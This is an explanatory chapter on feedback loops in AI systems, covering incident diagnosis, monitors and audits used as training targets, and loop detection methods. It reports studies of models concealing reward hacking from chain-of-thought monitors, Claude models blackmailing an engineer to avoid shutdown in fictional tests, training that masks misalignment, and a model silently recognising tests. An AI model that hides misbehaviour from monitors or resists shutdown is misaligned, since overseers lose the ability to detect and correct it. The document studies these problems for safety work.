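An AI agent can consider far more evidence than a health check, but its mistakes can be harder to notice. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They gave language models the title and a short summary of each incident, with the cause removed, and asked for the root cause and a remedy. When they checked three models' answers on 125 incidents by hand, only 26.4% of the root causes and 25.9% of the remedies were correct.

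The models often gave vague explanations or made up plausible ones, and they declined to name a cause in only 16 of 375 cases. In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer. One model gave the cause as the "backend service, API, or database handling file uploads". This answer scored well on automatic measures of similarity to the official account because it described the symptom in much the same words. A company that used such a score to decide which diagnoses to store would end up storing errors like this one.

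These percentages are a poor guide to the best current systems because they come from GPT-4.1 and two open models with 32 billion parameters, none of which had access to logs, measurements or tools. Agents that can search for evidence do better, but their diagnoses are often only partly right. Zhao and colleagues' survey cites OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark on which agents named the correct service in 76.0% of cases, traced a verified path from the cause to the symptom in 61.5%, and found the complete set of causes in 20.7%. An agent can therefore send engineers to the right service with the wrong explanation, and restarting that service may seem to confirm the explanation. Most benchmarks also use a single injected fault, while real incidents can involve several faults or a metastable failure.

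AI can already save time in real incidents. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent used by the team behind Kiro, Amazon's programming tool. When a model's responses began to stall early one Sunday morning, the agent delivered a diagnosis in under 14 minutes. It narrowed the problem to a software bug or a change in capacity, listed the evidence and recommended a next step, and the engineer on call made the decision. Leaving both explanations open helped the engineer see what was still uncertain. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), a talk by a reliability engineer at Anthropic, reports that Claude is excellent at reading logs but still struggles to tell causation from correlation.

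Wrong diagnoses also seem to be a common experience. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey in which 93% of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging tools. The figure also doesn't show how often this happened, since one wrong diagnosis among hundreds of good ones would be enough for a yes.

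### Who may act on a diagnosis

Few of the AI systems that researchers have tested are allowed to act on their own diagnoses. Of the 22 in Zhao and colleagues' survey, 14 only advise people, and six can choose what evidence to collect but can't change anything. The other two, Nissist and STRATUS, can make changes within set limits. Nissist carries out supported steps from troubleshooting guides and leaves the rest to engineers. Twenty engineers tried it on five incidents. STRATUS can undo its own changes, but the evidence for it comes from benchmarks. No controlled comparison has shown that either system improves recovery in a live service.

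Commercial products may go further. Eshun and colleagues describe agents from the software company ServiceNow that investigate incidents and make repairs, while a new Databricks product tests a fix on copied data and waits for a user's approval. These descriptions come from the vendors' own documents, so they cover what the products offer, not how well they work.

Human approval breaks the loop only if the person can judge the diagnosis. An engineer who wakes at night and reads a fluent explanation may check that the proposed action is safe without checking that the diagnosis is right. A safe action based on a wrong diagnosis does little immediate damage, but it can still create a false record.

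Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares putting AI agents on call to automating a control system, because operating a service means acting to keep it healthy. The agent then becomes a very complex part of the system it is supposed to diagnose, and Hochstein expects this to cause new kinds of incident. AWS's health checks are a simple precedent, since they led to the removal of healthy capacity from the service they were meant to protect.

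### Patches that hide causes

A quick patch often makes sense during an incident, because customers need the service before anyone understands the fault. It becomes a problem when engineers stop investigating once the symptoms go away. Suppose the payment team schedules a restart every Sunday, the alarm stops, and nobody looks for the cause. When a sale later doubles the traffic, the cache fills in half a week and the service fails on a Wednesday. By then the engineers may have forgotten why the restart exists. OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins was also a patch, but the company already knew the cause.

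Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a patch that hid a fault for months. The faults affected Claude, an AI model, but were ordinary software bugs that Anthropic doesn't attribute to any AI's decisions. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token on one type of chip, so they added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to calculations that used different levels of numerical precision. They fixed those calculations and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the root cause.

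The diagnosis missed a second bug, which sometimes made the software return completely wrong candidates for the next token. The workaround had been masking this bug, so some of Claude's answers got worse once the engineers removed the workaround. The bug was hard to study because its effects depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even switching on debugging tools could change them.

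Two other bugs were degrading answers at the same time. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing. The other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so user reports seemed contradictory and pointed to no single cause. Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

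Removing the workaround exposed the deeper bug, users complained, and the engineers eventually replaced the faulty method with an exact one. This fix depended on complaints from outside Anthropic's own tests. If the engineers had only restored the workaround, the answers might have improved while the bug remained.

People also work around unreliable tools, which can hide problems from their managers. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) applies a pattern that the researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker described for opaque new technology. The technology gives its users new abilities, so others expect more of them. It also brings new complications, which the users learn to work around, so everything seems to run smoothly from a distance. When a situation eventually arises that the workarounds can't handle, people who never saw the complications blame human error.

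In Allspaw's example, engineers use an AI agent to summarise alarms and suggest causes. Experienced engineers learn to cross-check it, but newer colleagues, who have never worked without it, rely on its answers. One day the agent leaves out a critical signal, an engineer applies the wrong fix and the incident gets worse. The company concludes that the engineer should have checked, although it had rewarded speed and never set aside time for checking.

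That conclusion is another diagnosis, and it can also reinforce itself. If the company responds by telling engineers to be more careful, the tool and the workload stay the same, and the next failure will seem to confirm that people are the weak point. Allspaw constructed these scenarios to see whether the pattern could plausibly fit AI, so they don't show how often it happens. The reasoning is still useful to anyone who writes an incident report, because almost any failure will seem to support "human error" as the cause.

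### When incident records help

Keeping no incident records would be worse for most teams. Failures recur, and recognising a known one is usually easier than working out its cause again. Somarouthu's team had years of written procedures and notes on past incidents, which it could give to its agent as guidance.

Experiments support parts of this argument. Zhao and colleagues' survey cites Flow-of-Action, a system that located the fault in 64.0% of test cases when it followed written procedures, compared with 35.5% for an agent without them. Tran and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the five most similar past incidents before each new one. Its answers became modestly closer in meaning to the official accounts, more consistently for remedies than for causes. But the wrong answer about file uploads also scored well on this kind of measure, so the improvement is weak evidence of better diagnosis.

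Failed diagnoses can also be useful once corrected. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 37 failed attempts from a benchmark of 86 cloud-operations tasks and had a model rewrite each one as a corrected plan, using a successful attempt at a similar fault as a reference. With these plans as guidance, the agent's average success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points, and its results varied 35% less from run to run. Because the plans guided new attempts at the tasks that had failed, the result shows that corrected records help when the same fault returns, but it is weaker evidence that they help with unfamiliar faults.

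Direct evidence from live services is missing. Zhao and colleagues found no study of these AI systems in which a stored incident made a later repair easier. Such a study could compare repair times for repeated incidents between agents with and without access to past records.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Suppose the team gets 30% of its diagnoses wrong without records and then begins to consult one similar record for each incident. A correct record rescues half of the diagnoses that would have been wrong, and a wrong record spoils half of those that would have been right. As before, half of the wrongly diagnosed incidents clear by themselves and enter the records as confirmed. If r is the share of records that are wrong, the share of wrong diagnoses in the next round is

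0.15 + 0.5 · r

When r is 18%, the error rate falls from 30% to about 24%, then settles at about 21% after a few more rounds. The loop's gain is only about 0.3, so the false records don't multiply. If the team kept only records whose cause it had tested, the rate would fall to 15%. Unchecked records are better than none here, but they lose about 40% of the possible benefit.

The result reverses if wrong records mislead people but correct ones don't help, perhaps because they are too vague to use. The error rate then rises from 30% to about 38%.

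To test a suspected cause, a team needs evidence that a coincidental recovery couldn't produce. The payment team could restore the old release on half of its servers and leave the new one on the rest. If memory keeps filling only on the servers with the new release, heavy traffic isn't the cause. This test takes longer than a restart, but the next engineer can rely on the recorded diagnosis.

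## When monitors, classifiers and audits become training targets

The payment team's weekly restart silenced the alarm without fixing the fault, and AI developers can do much the same through training. When a monitor, classifier or audit detects a fault in a model, the obvious response is to train the model until the measure no longer detects it. This may remove the fault, or it may teach the model to behave in ways the measure misses, which makes a low reading weaker evidence that the fault is gone. The feedback loop is complete when the team trusts the low reading and stops looking for the fault.

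### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists described this problem long before it arose with language models. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to track.

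School tests illustrate both Goodhart's law and Campbell's law. Scores can be a fair guide to learning until teachers start teaching to the test. Scores then rise faster than learning, as Goodhart's law predicts, and pupils miss lessons on whatever the test leaves out, which is the distortion that worried Campbell.

Unlike a teacher who teaches to the test, a model can learn to game a measure without knowing what it is. If hiding a fault lowers the measure by as much as removing it, training rewards both equally.

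### Telling a repair from a masked fault

Let f be the share of a model's answers that contain some fault, and let d be the share of those faults that the measure detects. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate is

m = d · f

Suppose 10% of the answers from a shop's AI assistant contain an invented policy and a monitor detects 80% of these, so it flags 8% of all answers. After a round of training, it flags 2%. If the monitor still detects 80% of invented policies, only 2.5% of answers now contain one and the training has largely worked. But the monitor would also flag 2% if 10% of answers still contained an invented policy and its detection rate had fallen to 20%, in which case customers would be no better off.

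Training can also do some of each. Suppose every round removes a tenth of the fault and halves the detection rate.

| Rounds of training | Answers with the fault | Faults detected | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| 1 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 10% | 0.7% |

After three rounds, the measured rate has fallen by 91%, but the fault has fallen by only 27%. The fault is masked but not amplified, because it isn't growing.

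A measure can mislead even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, all with a true fault rate of 10%, tests each on 100 cases and releases the one with the fewest faults. By luck alone, that version will typically show a fault rate of about 5% in the test. On 100 new cases, it would show about 10%.

### The argument for keeping monitors out of training

The argument that training on a measure will blind the people who rely on it has three premises:

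1. The measure is imperfect. It misses some faults, or responds to something that only accompanies them.
2. Training can lower the measure without lowering the fault.
3. The team has no other measure that the training left unaffected.

If all three hold, a falling measure is not evidence that the problem has been fixed. Everyone agrees that monitors are imperfect, but they disagree about how easily training exploits the flaws and whether developers would notice.

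Much of the evidence concerns the chain of thought that many models write before they answer, which developers read for signs that the model intends to cheat. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, tested this by having GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more capable model on programming tasks. GPT-4o detected reward hacking much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. When the researchers made a chain-of-thought monitor part of the reward, light training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With heavier training, the agents kept cheating but showed less of it in their reasoning.

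*The Most Forbidden Technique*, a post on the blog thezvi, concludes from this work that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the method they use to detect misbehavior. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the damage depended on the amount of training. But a developer who doesn't know how much training is safe has a good reason to follow the absolute rule.

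### Google's accidental penalty

Google accidentally broke this rule in a small training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run did not contribute to any released model.

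| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often words related to hacking appeared | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The last row gives shares of the reward hacks, not of all the model's solutions, so it doesn't show how often the model cheated. The 61% is a fall in the use of certain words, and the number of openly admitted hacks may have fallen much less. Suppose the model committed 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the rise in suspicious features. The unmentioned hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, and the openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, a drop of only 10%. The model may have used fewer of those words for each hack, or dropped them from solutions that weren't hacks.

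The best available sign of actual hacking went up, so it would be badly wrong to read the 61% as progress. This is the clearest support for the premise that training can lower a measure of a fault without reducing the fault itself. In a similar Google run where the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. The penalty may not have caused the rise in hacking, though, because models often learn to exploit a reward as training goes on, whether or not anyone penalises their reasoning.

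The damage was limited because someone reading the model's reasoning at the end of the run would still have found mentions of about 64% of its hacks. Google could also examine the solutions themselves, so it could see that reading the reasoning had become a less reliable way to detect hacks.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI reported a similar accident in May 2026. While training several recent models, it had used graders (language models whose scores feed into the reward) that could read the chain of thought. It discovered this after building a system to detect such errors automatically and running it on past training. The company found no clear damage and concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

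The safety organisation Redwood Research discussed an early draft with OpenAI, which then added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI and sets out the two main lines of evidence.

Reading the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores. Graders that could see it agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. A general score for monitorability, or how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI reran the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that score. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader had scored 1.5% of trajectories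 (complete attempts at a task).

Redwood Research regards this as moderately strong evidence because it rules out a large effect, though a small one could have gone unnoticed. If graders with different prompts already disagree 3% of the time, a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would not stand out.

Redwood gives an example of what such an effect could do. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 of every million trajectories overall, and the grader marked down only those. Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the monitorability score would not change. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would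 be early evidence that the model had such a goal.

Redwood's reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. That judgement rests partly on trust, since OpenAI supported some of its statements with evidence it didn't share. The reviewer added that the case would not convince someone who assumed OpenAI had picked its evidence selectively.

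Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake on a larger share of its training. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed the models' reasoning to the reward in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but only in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical problems.

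### Why the results differ

How much a model learns to leave out of its reasoning depends on both how much of the reasoning the grader sees and how strongly it affects the score. If a grader sees 8% of the reasoning and this accounts for 0.1% of its scores, the pressure on the reasoning is 0.008% of the total. If the grader sees 1.5% and the effect is 1%, the pressure is 0.015%, nearly twice as much.

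Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so a model lost reward directly when it wrote about taking one. OpenAI's graders apparently gave little weight to the reasoning. Anthropic's case is harder to judge. If the reward depended only on whether the task succeeded, exposing the reasoning would have had no effect. But a grader that read an open plan to cheat might well have given a lower score.

The total amount of training also matters, but OpenAI treats that figure as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research guesses that training GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. With 1.5% exposure and a 1% effect, that is equivalent to training directly on 1.5 billion tokens of reasoning, which may be more than almost any published experiment has used. OpenAI ran experiments to address this worry, and all but one exposed more samples than the training of any released model had. The properties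 it tracked, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties but notes that rare admissions might respond to training at a different speed.

The two companies also measured different things. Google looked for mentions of the behaviour it had penalised, while OpenAI used a general score, which could stay the same even if one rare kind of statement disappeared. To make the results comparable, OpenAI could train two copies of a model, one with the exposed graders and one without, and count specific admissions in each.

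The results so far are compatible. A penalty aimed at a behaviour that the model often wrote about hid part of that behaviour, and weak, incidental exposure caused no loss that OpenAI could detect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for calculating how much each training pressure makes a given trait more common, which may allow better estimates of such pressures.

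Redwood thinks other routes may matter more than these accidents. Training on final answers can also change the reasoning, even if no grader reads it. OpenAI also sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, as it did in the goblin case, so a model that had learned to leave something out could pass that behavior on to later models. Such an omission would be harder to find than the goblins were, because staff can't search the training data for a sentence that the earlier model never wrote.

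Developers can look for a second measure inside the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes detecting it with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Such a probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it would face the same problem as the written reasoning if a developer began to train on its readings.

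### Training on audit findings

An audit tests only a sample of a model's behaviour, so a team can fix every error it finds and still leave most of the errors in place. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 10,000 kinds of question and gets 1,000 of them wrong. An audit of 200 kinds finds about 20 errors, and the team trains the model on the right answers to those. If this training doesn't change the model's answers to other kinds of question, repeating the audit finds no errors, but an audit of 200 new kinds still finds about 20.

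How much carries over depends on what the model learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. No test with the coin in its usual place could have distinguished this from learning to collect the coin.

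*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this using an audit finding at Anthropic. Claude 4 models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the unethical option. They then measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

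| Training data | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

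The last two methods did equally well on the tests, but their results differed in a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result, despite using far less training data, while training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour outside the tests. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

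Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those test-like scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

The advice data show that an audit finding can also lead to a real repair. In those conversations the user has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, whereas in the tests the AI has to act, so the improvement in the tests had to come from something more general than familiarity with them. Claude rewrote each answer in the data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%.

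Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. None of this material was written to target blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Even the successful methods warrant some caution. The researchers compared many datasets on the same few tests, so part of the winner's advantage could be luck, as with the 20 identical models. But a fall from 22% to 1% is too large for luck to explain much of it. The researchers also acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

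Training directly on a finding can still be the right choice. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for a narrow fault, such as a particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). A test can cover nearly all of a fault that small, whereas the blackmail scenarios were only a sample of a much larger problem.

### Test material in the training data

A test can become a training target without anybody deciding to train on it. Once researchers publish a test, people discuss it and reproduce parts of it online, and a developer may collect those pages as training data for the next model. That model can then score well because it has memorised the expected answer or recognises the scenario. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by experimenting on models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail test. This precaution won't work for a model whose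 training data is more recent than the test.

Leaked test material might also worsen the behaviour that the test was designed to measure. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in fiction. In one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Published accounts of models blackmailing engineers add to the text that shows AIs behaving badly, so a model trained on them could come to expect such behaviour from an AI.

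Anthropic discusses contamination and "Goodharting" under one heading in its risk update, which makes sense because either can produce a good test score without improving the model's behaviour. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI introduced after withdrawing its GPT-4o update could lose their value the same way if their contents reached the training data.

A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and found that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests without writing this down. An auditor who read only the written reasoning would have missed those suspicions and could have overestimated how well the model behaves when it doesn't suspect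 a test. The finding isn't evidence of contamination, since an artificial scenario can look like a test to a model that has never seen it, or evidence that the accidental exposure during Anthropic's training made the model less open.

### Classifiers retrained on their own flags

Developers can lose track of which harmful requests a safety classifier misses, even if nobody trains the main model to get past it. Companies often have staff check only the requests that the classifier flags, because checking everything would cost too much. If the developers then retrain the classifier on the checked requests, it learns only from requests it had already flagged, which is the same problem of selective labels that the bank has.

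Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a month. Of these, 800 resemble the classifier's training examples, and it flags 90% of them. The other 200 are of a newer kind, and it flags only 10%. It therefore catches 740 harmful requests, 720 familiar and 20 new, and misses 260. Staff confirm the 740. The new kind makes up 20% of harmful requests but less than 3% of the confirmed examples, so the retrained classifier has few examples of it to learn from.

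The result is worse if the developers treat every unflagged request as harmless. Missed cases are then recorded as harmless, much as false alarms were recorded as deaths in the hospital simulation. The training data contain 180 requests of the new kind labeled "allowed" and 20 labeled "blocked". A classifier that picks the more common label will allow all 200, so the misses rise from 180 to 200 and the next round of confirmed cases includes none of the new kind.

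The company would not see this in its own figures. In its records, the classifier caught all 740 known harmful requests, or 100%, when the true figure is 74%.

Staff corrections can push a classifier further toward allowing requests. When it flags a harmless request by mistake, a reviewer clears it, and the next version learns to allow similar ones. Harmful requests that it misses get no such correction, because nobody reviews them. Over several rounds, the company could see fewer false alarms and less work for its reviewers while more harmful requests got through. This example shows how the loop works, not how often real companies retrain their classifiers this way. Outside reports can interrupt the loop, such as when a victim complains or a researcher finds a harmful request that the classifier allowed.

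Reviewing a random sample of unflagged requests would reveal the gap, but it takes a lot of work when harm is rare. In the example, 1,000 such requests would contain only two or three harmful ones. Developers therefore have a good reason to let a classifier choose what to examine. OpenAI describes a method called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the most valuable data for safety evaluations. This kind of selection can find many more examples for the same effort, but developers can't tell from the selected cases alone how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

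## How to detect and contain a loop in a running system

Accuracy figures miss errors when the system has influenced the test labels, much as the developers of a safety classifier can count the harmful requests it flags but not the ones it misses. Suppose the shop's assistant gets 8% of answers wrong and the test labels are all correct, so it scores 92%. A year later it gets 20% wrong, but the labels now repeat 80% of its errors, so only 4% of answers count as wrong and its score rises to 96%.

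The developers need test cases the system didn't select, labeled by people who haven't seen its output. Adding more test cases like the existing ones won't help, because their labels come from the same loop.

Even accurate logs can lead to wrong conclusions about cause and effect. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from the ads on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Users clicked the second ad on 7.5% of pages where the model predicted a high click rate for the top ad, and on 6.2% of other pages, so a popular top ad seemed to help the one below it. But the difference reversed when the researchers separated pages by the second ad's predicted click rate. Where that rate was low, users clicked the second ad on 4.8% of pages with a popular top ad and 5.1% of the others. Where it was high, they clicked it on 15.6% and 18.1%. The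 likely explanation is that people who want to buy something click more on every ad. Other hidden causes could reverse the result again, and more data of this kind would not rule them out.

### Holdback groups

A holdback group is a randomly chosen set of cases that the system does not influence, kept for comparison. The shop could send 5% of returns questions to staff who answer from the official policy and see neither the assistant's suggestions nor the handbook. Because the assistant has not influenced these answers, the shop can run it on the same questions and compare the results to find its true error rate.

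To measure the loop's gain, the shop also needs a second copy of the service that learns only from held-back conversations. Suppose the error is 6.6 points this month. Next month, the ordinary service gets 9.3% of answers wrong and the separate copy gets 2% wrong. The loop accounts for the 7.3-point difference, so its gain is 7.3 / 6.6, or about 1.1.

This works only if the system's influence doesn't leak into the group. If the separate copy's staff read the ordinary handbook, both services share part of the loop and the gain looks smaller than it is. Bing could easily divide its users at random, but separating advertisers was harder because each ad auction involves several of them, so a change for some affects the others. Bottou and colleagues thought it probably impossible to control for users and advertisers at once. Their experiments with separate groups also typically took a couple of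 months.

### Random exploration and reweighting

A system can also explore, which means that it sometimes makes a random decision it would not normally make. If the code records the probability of each decision at the time, analysts can later correct for the cases that the system rarely let anyone observe. Let pᵢ be the probability of observing case i, and yᵢ its outcome. The estimated average over all n cases is

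(1/n) · the sum of yᵢ/pᵢ over the observed cases

so a case observed with probability 0.1 counts ten times.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans. It lends to the 500 whom its model approves and to a random 10% of the other 500. Of the approved borrowers, 50 default. Of the 50 borrowers chosen at random, 15 default. The raw default rate is 65 out of 550, or 11.8%. Giving each randomly chosen borrower a weight of 10 makes the rate (50 + 15·10)/1,000, or 20%, which is the rate the bank would see if it lent to everyone on the same terms.

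The drawback is a less certain estimate. If 150 of the 500 rejected applicants would have defaulted, a 10% sample will contain 15 of them, give or take about 3.7. Weighting each by ten multiplies that error too, so the 20% estimate is typically off by 3.7 points. If p is the probability of accepting a rejected applicant, each potential default adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated total, which is 9 when p is 0.1 and 99 when p is 0.01. If the bank accepted only 1% of rejected applicants, the typical error would be about 12 points, too large for the estimate to be very useful.

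Records with very large weights can make the estimate unstable, so Bottou and colleagues leave them out. This steadies the estimate but biases it. They then calculate how large the bias could be and report it separately from the ordinary sampling error. A large sampling error means the team needs more data of the same kind, while a large possible bias means the system has barely explored the cases in question and the team needs to randomise more. The possible bias matters most for detecting a loop, because the loop can hide errors in rarely observed cases. Reweighting cannot correct for cases that nobody ever observes, such as crimes in a district without patrols.

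The method worked well on Bing. Over five weeks, the researchers randomly varied the minimum score that an ad needed for a prominent position, mostly between about half and 1.7 times the usual level. They used data from 22 million result pages to estimate the effect of a different minimum. The results of a separate test, with the minimum lowered by about 18%, closely matched the estimate.

But these estimates assume that users and advertisers don't react to the change. Reweighting corrects for which decisions appear in the records, but not for people who gradually learn to ignore ads or leave. To detect such slow loops, a company needs to exclude the same group of users from the change for months.

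### Tests for a loop

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, look for a loop by tracking how many of a model's residuals, the gaps between its predictions and the outcomes, lie very close to zero after each round. Suppose a model estimates house prices with a typical error of £20,000, so about 4% of sales fall within £1,000 of its estimate. If half of all sellers then start to charge exactly what the model estimates, the figure rises to 52%, although the model is no better at valuing houses.

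Shrinking residuals are a reason to investigate but don't prove there is a loop, because residuals also shrink when a model really improves. The company could compare sales in which the buyer and seller saw the model's price estimate with a random group in which neither did. If residuals shrink only in the first group, the estimates are probably changing the prices. Veprikov and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data. They also cite earlier work in which Khritankov proved sufficient conditions for such a loop and gave a procedure for measuring them. The risk is highest when many people use the predictions and follow them closely.

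Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, describe a more direct test. Before developers train a model, they assign one of two predictions to each case by coin toss and compare the outcomes. Because the prediction has nothing to do with the case, a difference between the groups must come from the prediction itself or from chance. Let s be the sum of the two outcome rates and d the difference between them. At the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

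N = 3.84 · (2s − s²)/(2d²)

cases. If the rates are 50% and 60%, that is about 190 per group, but for 50% and 51% it is about 19,200. Even these numbers give only about an even chance of detecting the effect, and an 80% chance takes roughly twice as many. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. The simple comparison also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If it makes some people more likely to default and others less likely, the averages may match and the test may find nothing.

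Once a system has gone through several rounds, its performance figures are also less certain than they look. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show that each new estimate contains fresh sampling error plus error inherited from earlier rounds. In the simplest case, with one parameter, let v be the variance that each round adds and g the gain. The total variance then settles at

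v/(1 − g²)

With a gain of 0.8, this is 2.8 times v. If an analyst considered only the latest round, their 95% confidence interval would contain the stable value about 76% of the time. Gao and colleagues found this overconfidence in several settings, including a language-model router whose choices determined which answers entered its own training data. Their correction requires an estimate of how strongly the model changes its data, which a team can get by running slightly altered versions of the model.

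### Lowering the gain

Most ways of containing a loop change either the gain g or the fresh error b in e(t+1) = g·e(t) + b. In the shop, b was 2 points and g was 1.1, with 0.6 from training and 0.5 from the handbook. The table shows what several measures would do there.

| Measure | Gain | Fresh error per round | Where the error settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 2 points | It keeps growing |
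| Repair half of the original fault | 1.1 | 1 point | It keeps growing, at half the size |
| Take half the training examples from staff who use the official policy | 0.8 | 2 points | 10 points |
| Check records, removing 60% of wrong ones before they reach training or the handbook | 0.44 | 2 points | 3.6 points |
| Check answers, correcting 60% of wrong ones before customers see them | 0.44 | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
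| Keep everything that comes from the assistant out of training and the handbook | 0 | 2 points | 2 points |

Outside data lowers the loop's gain by diluting the system's own output. For example, developers can keep human-written text in a language model's training set. Checking answers works better than applying the same check to records because it also stops some new errors.

To keep the assistant's output out of training, the shop has to know where each record came from. Its code could mark every answer with its author and, if the assistant wrote it, the model version. The marks have to stay with the text when staff copy it into the handbook, and staff answers that rely on the handbook need marks too. In this example, the shop would need to catch only about 9% of the copied errors to bring the gain below 1. If it caught half, the error would settle at 4.4 points. An agent that stores its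 past runs needs similar marks, because it can relearn a deleted lesson from runs that the lesson influenced.

### Buying time and going back

A staged release gives a new version to a few users first. If 5% of the shop's customers use it, only a twentieth as many of its mistakes enter the records as in a full release, and the other customers provide a comparison. But the trial has to last longer than one cycle of the loop. If the model is fine-tuned monthly, a three-day trial can reveal the new version's own mistakes but not the effects of training on them. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a loop's effects may become visible only after a system has been in use for some time.

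Limiting how often or how far a system can change also gives operators more time to respond. At a gain of 1.1, an inherited error doubles in about seven rounds. That takes a day and a half if a company releases a new version every five hours, and seven months if it releases one a month. These limits should apply only to automatic updates, because limiting staff corrections would delay the repair.

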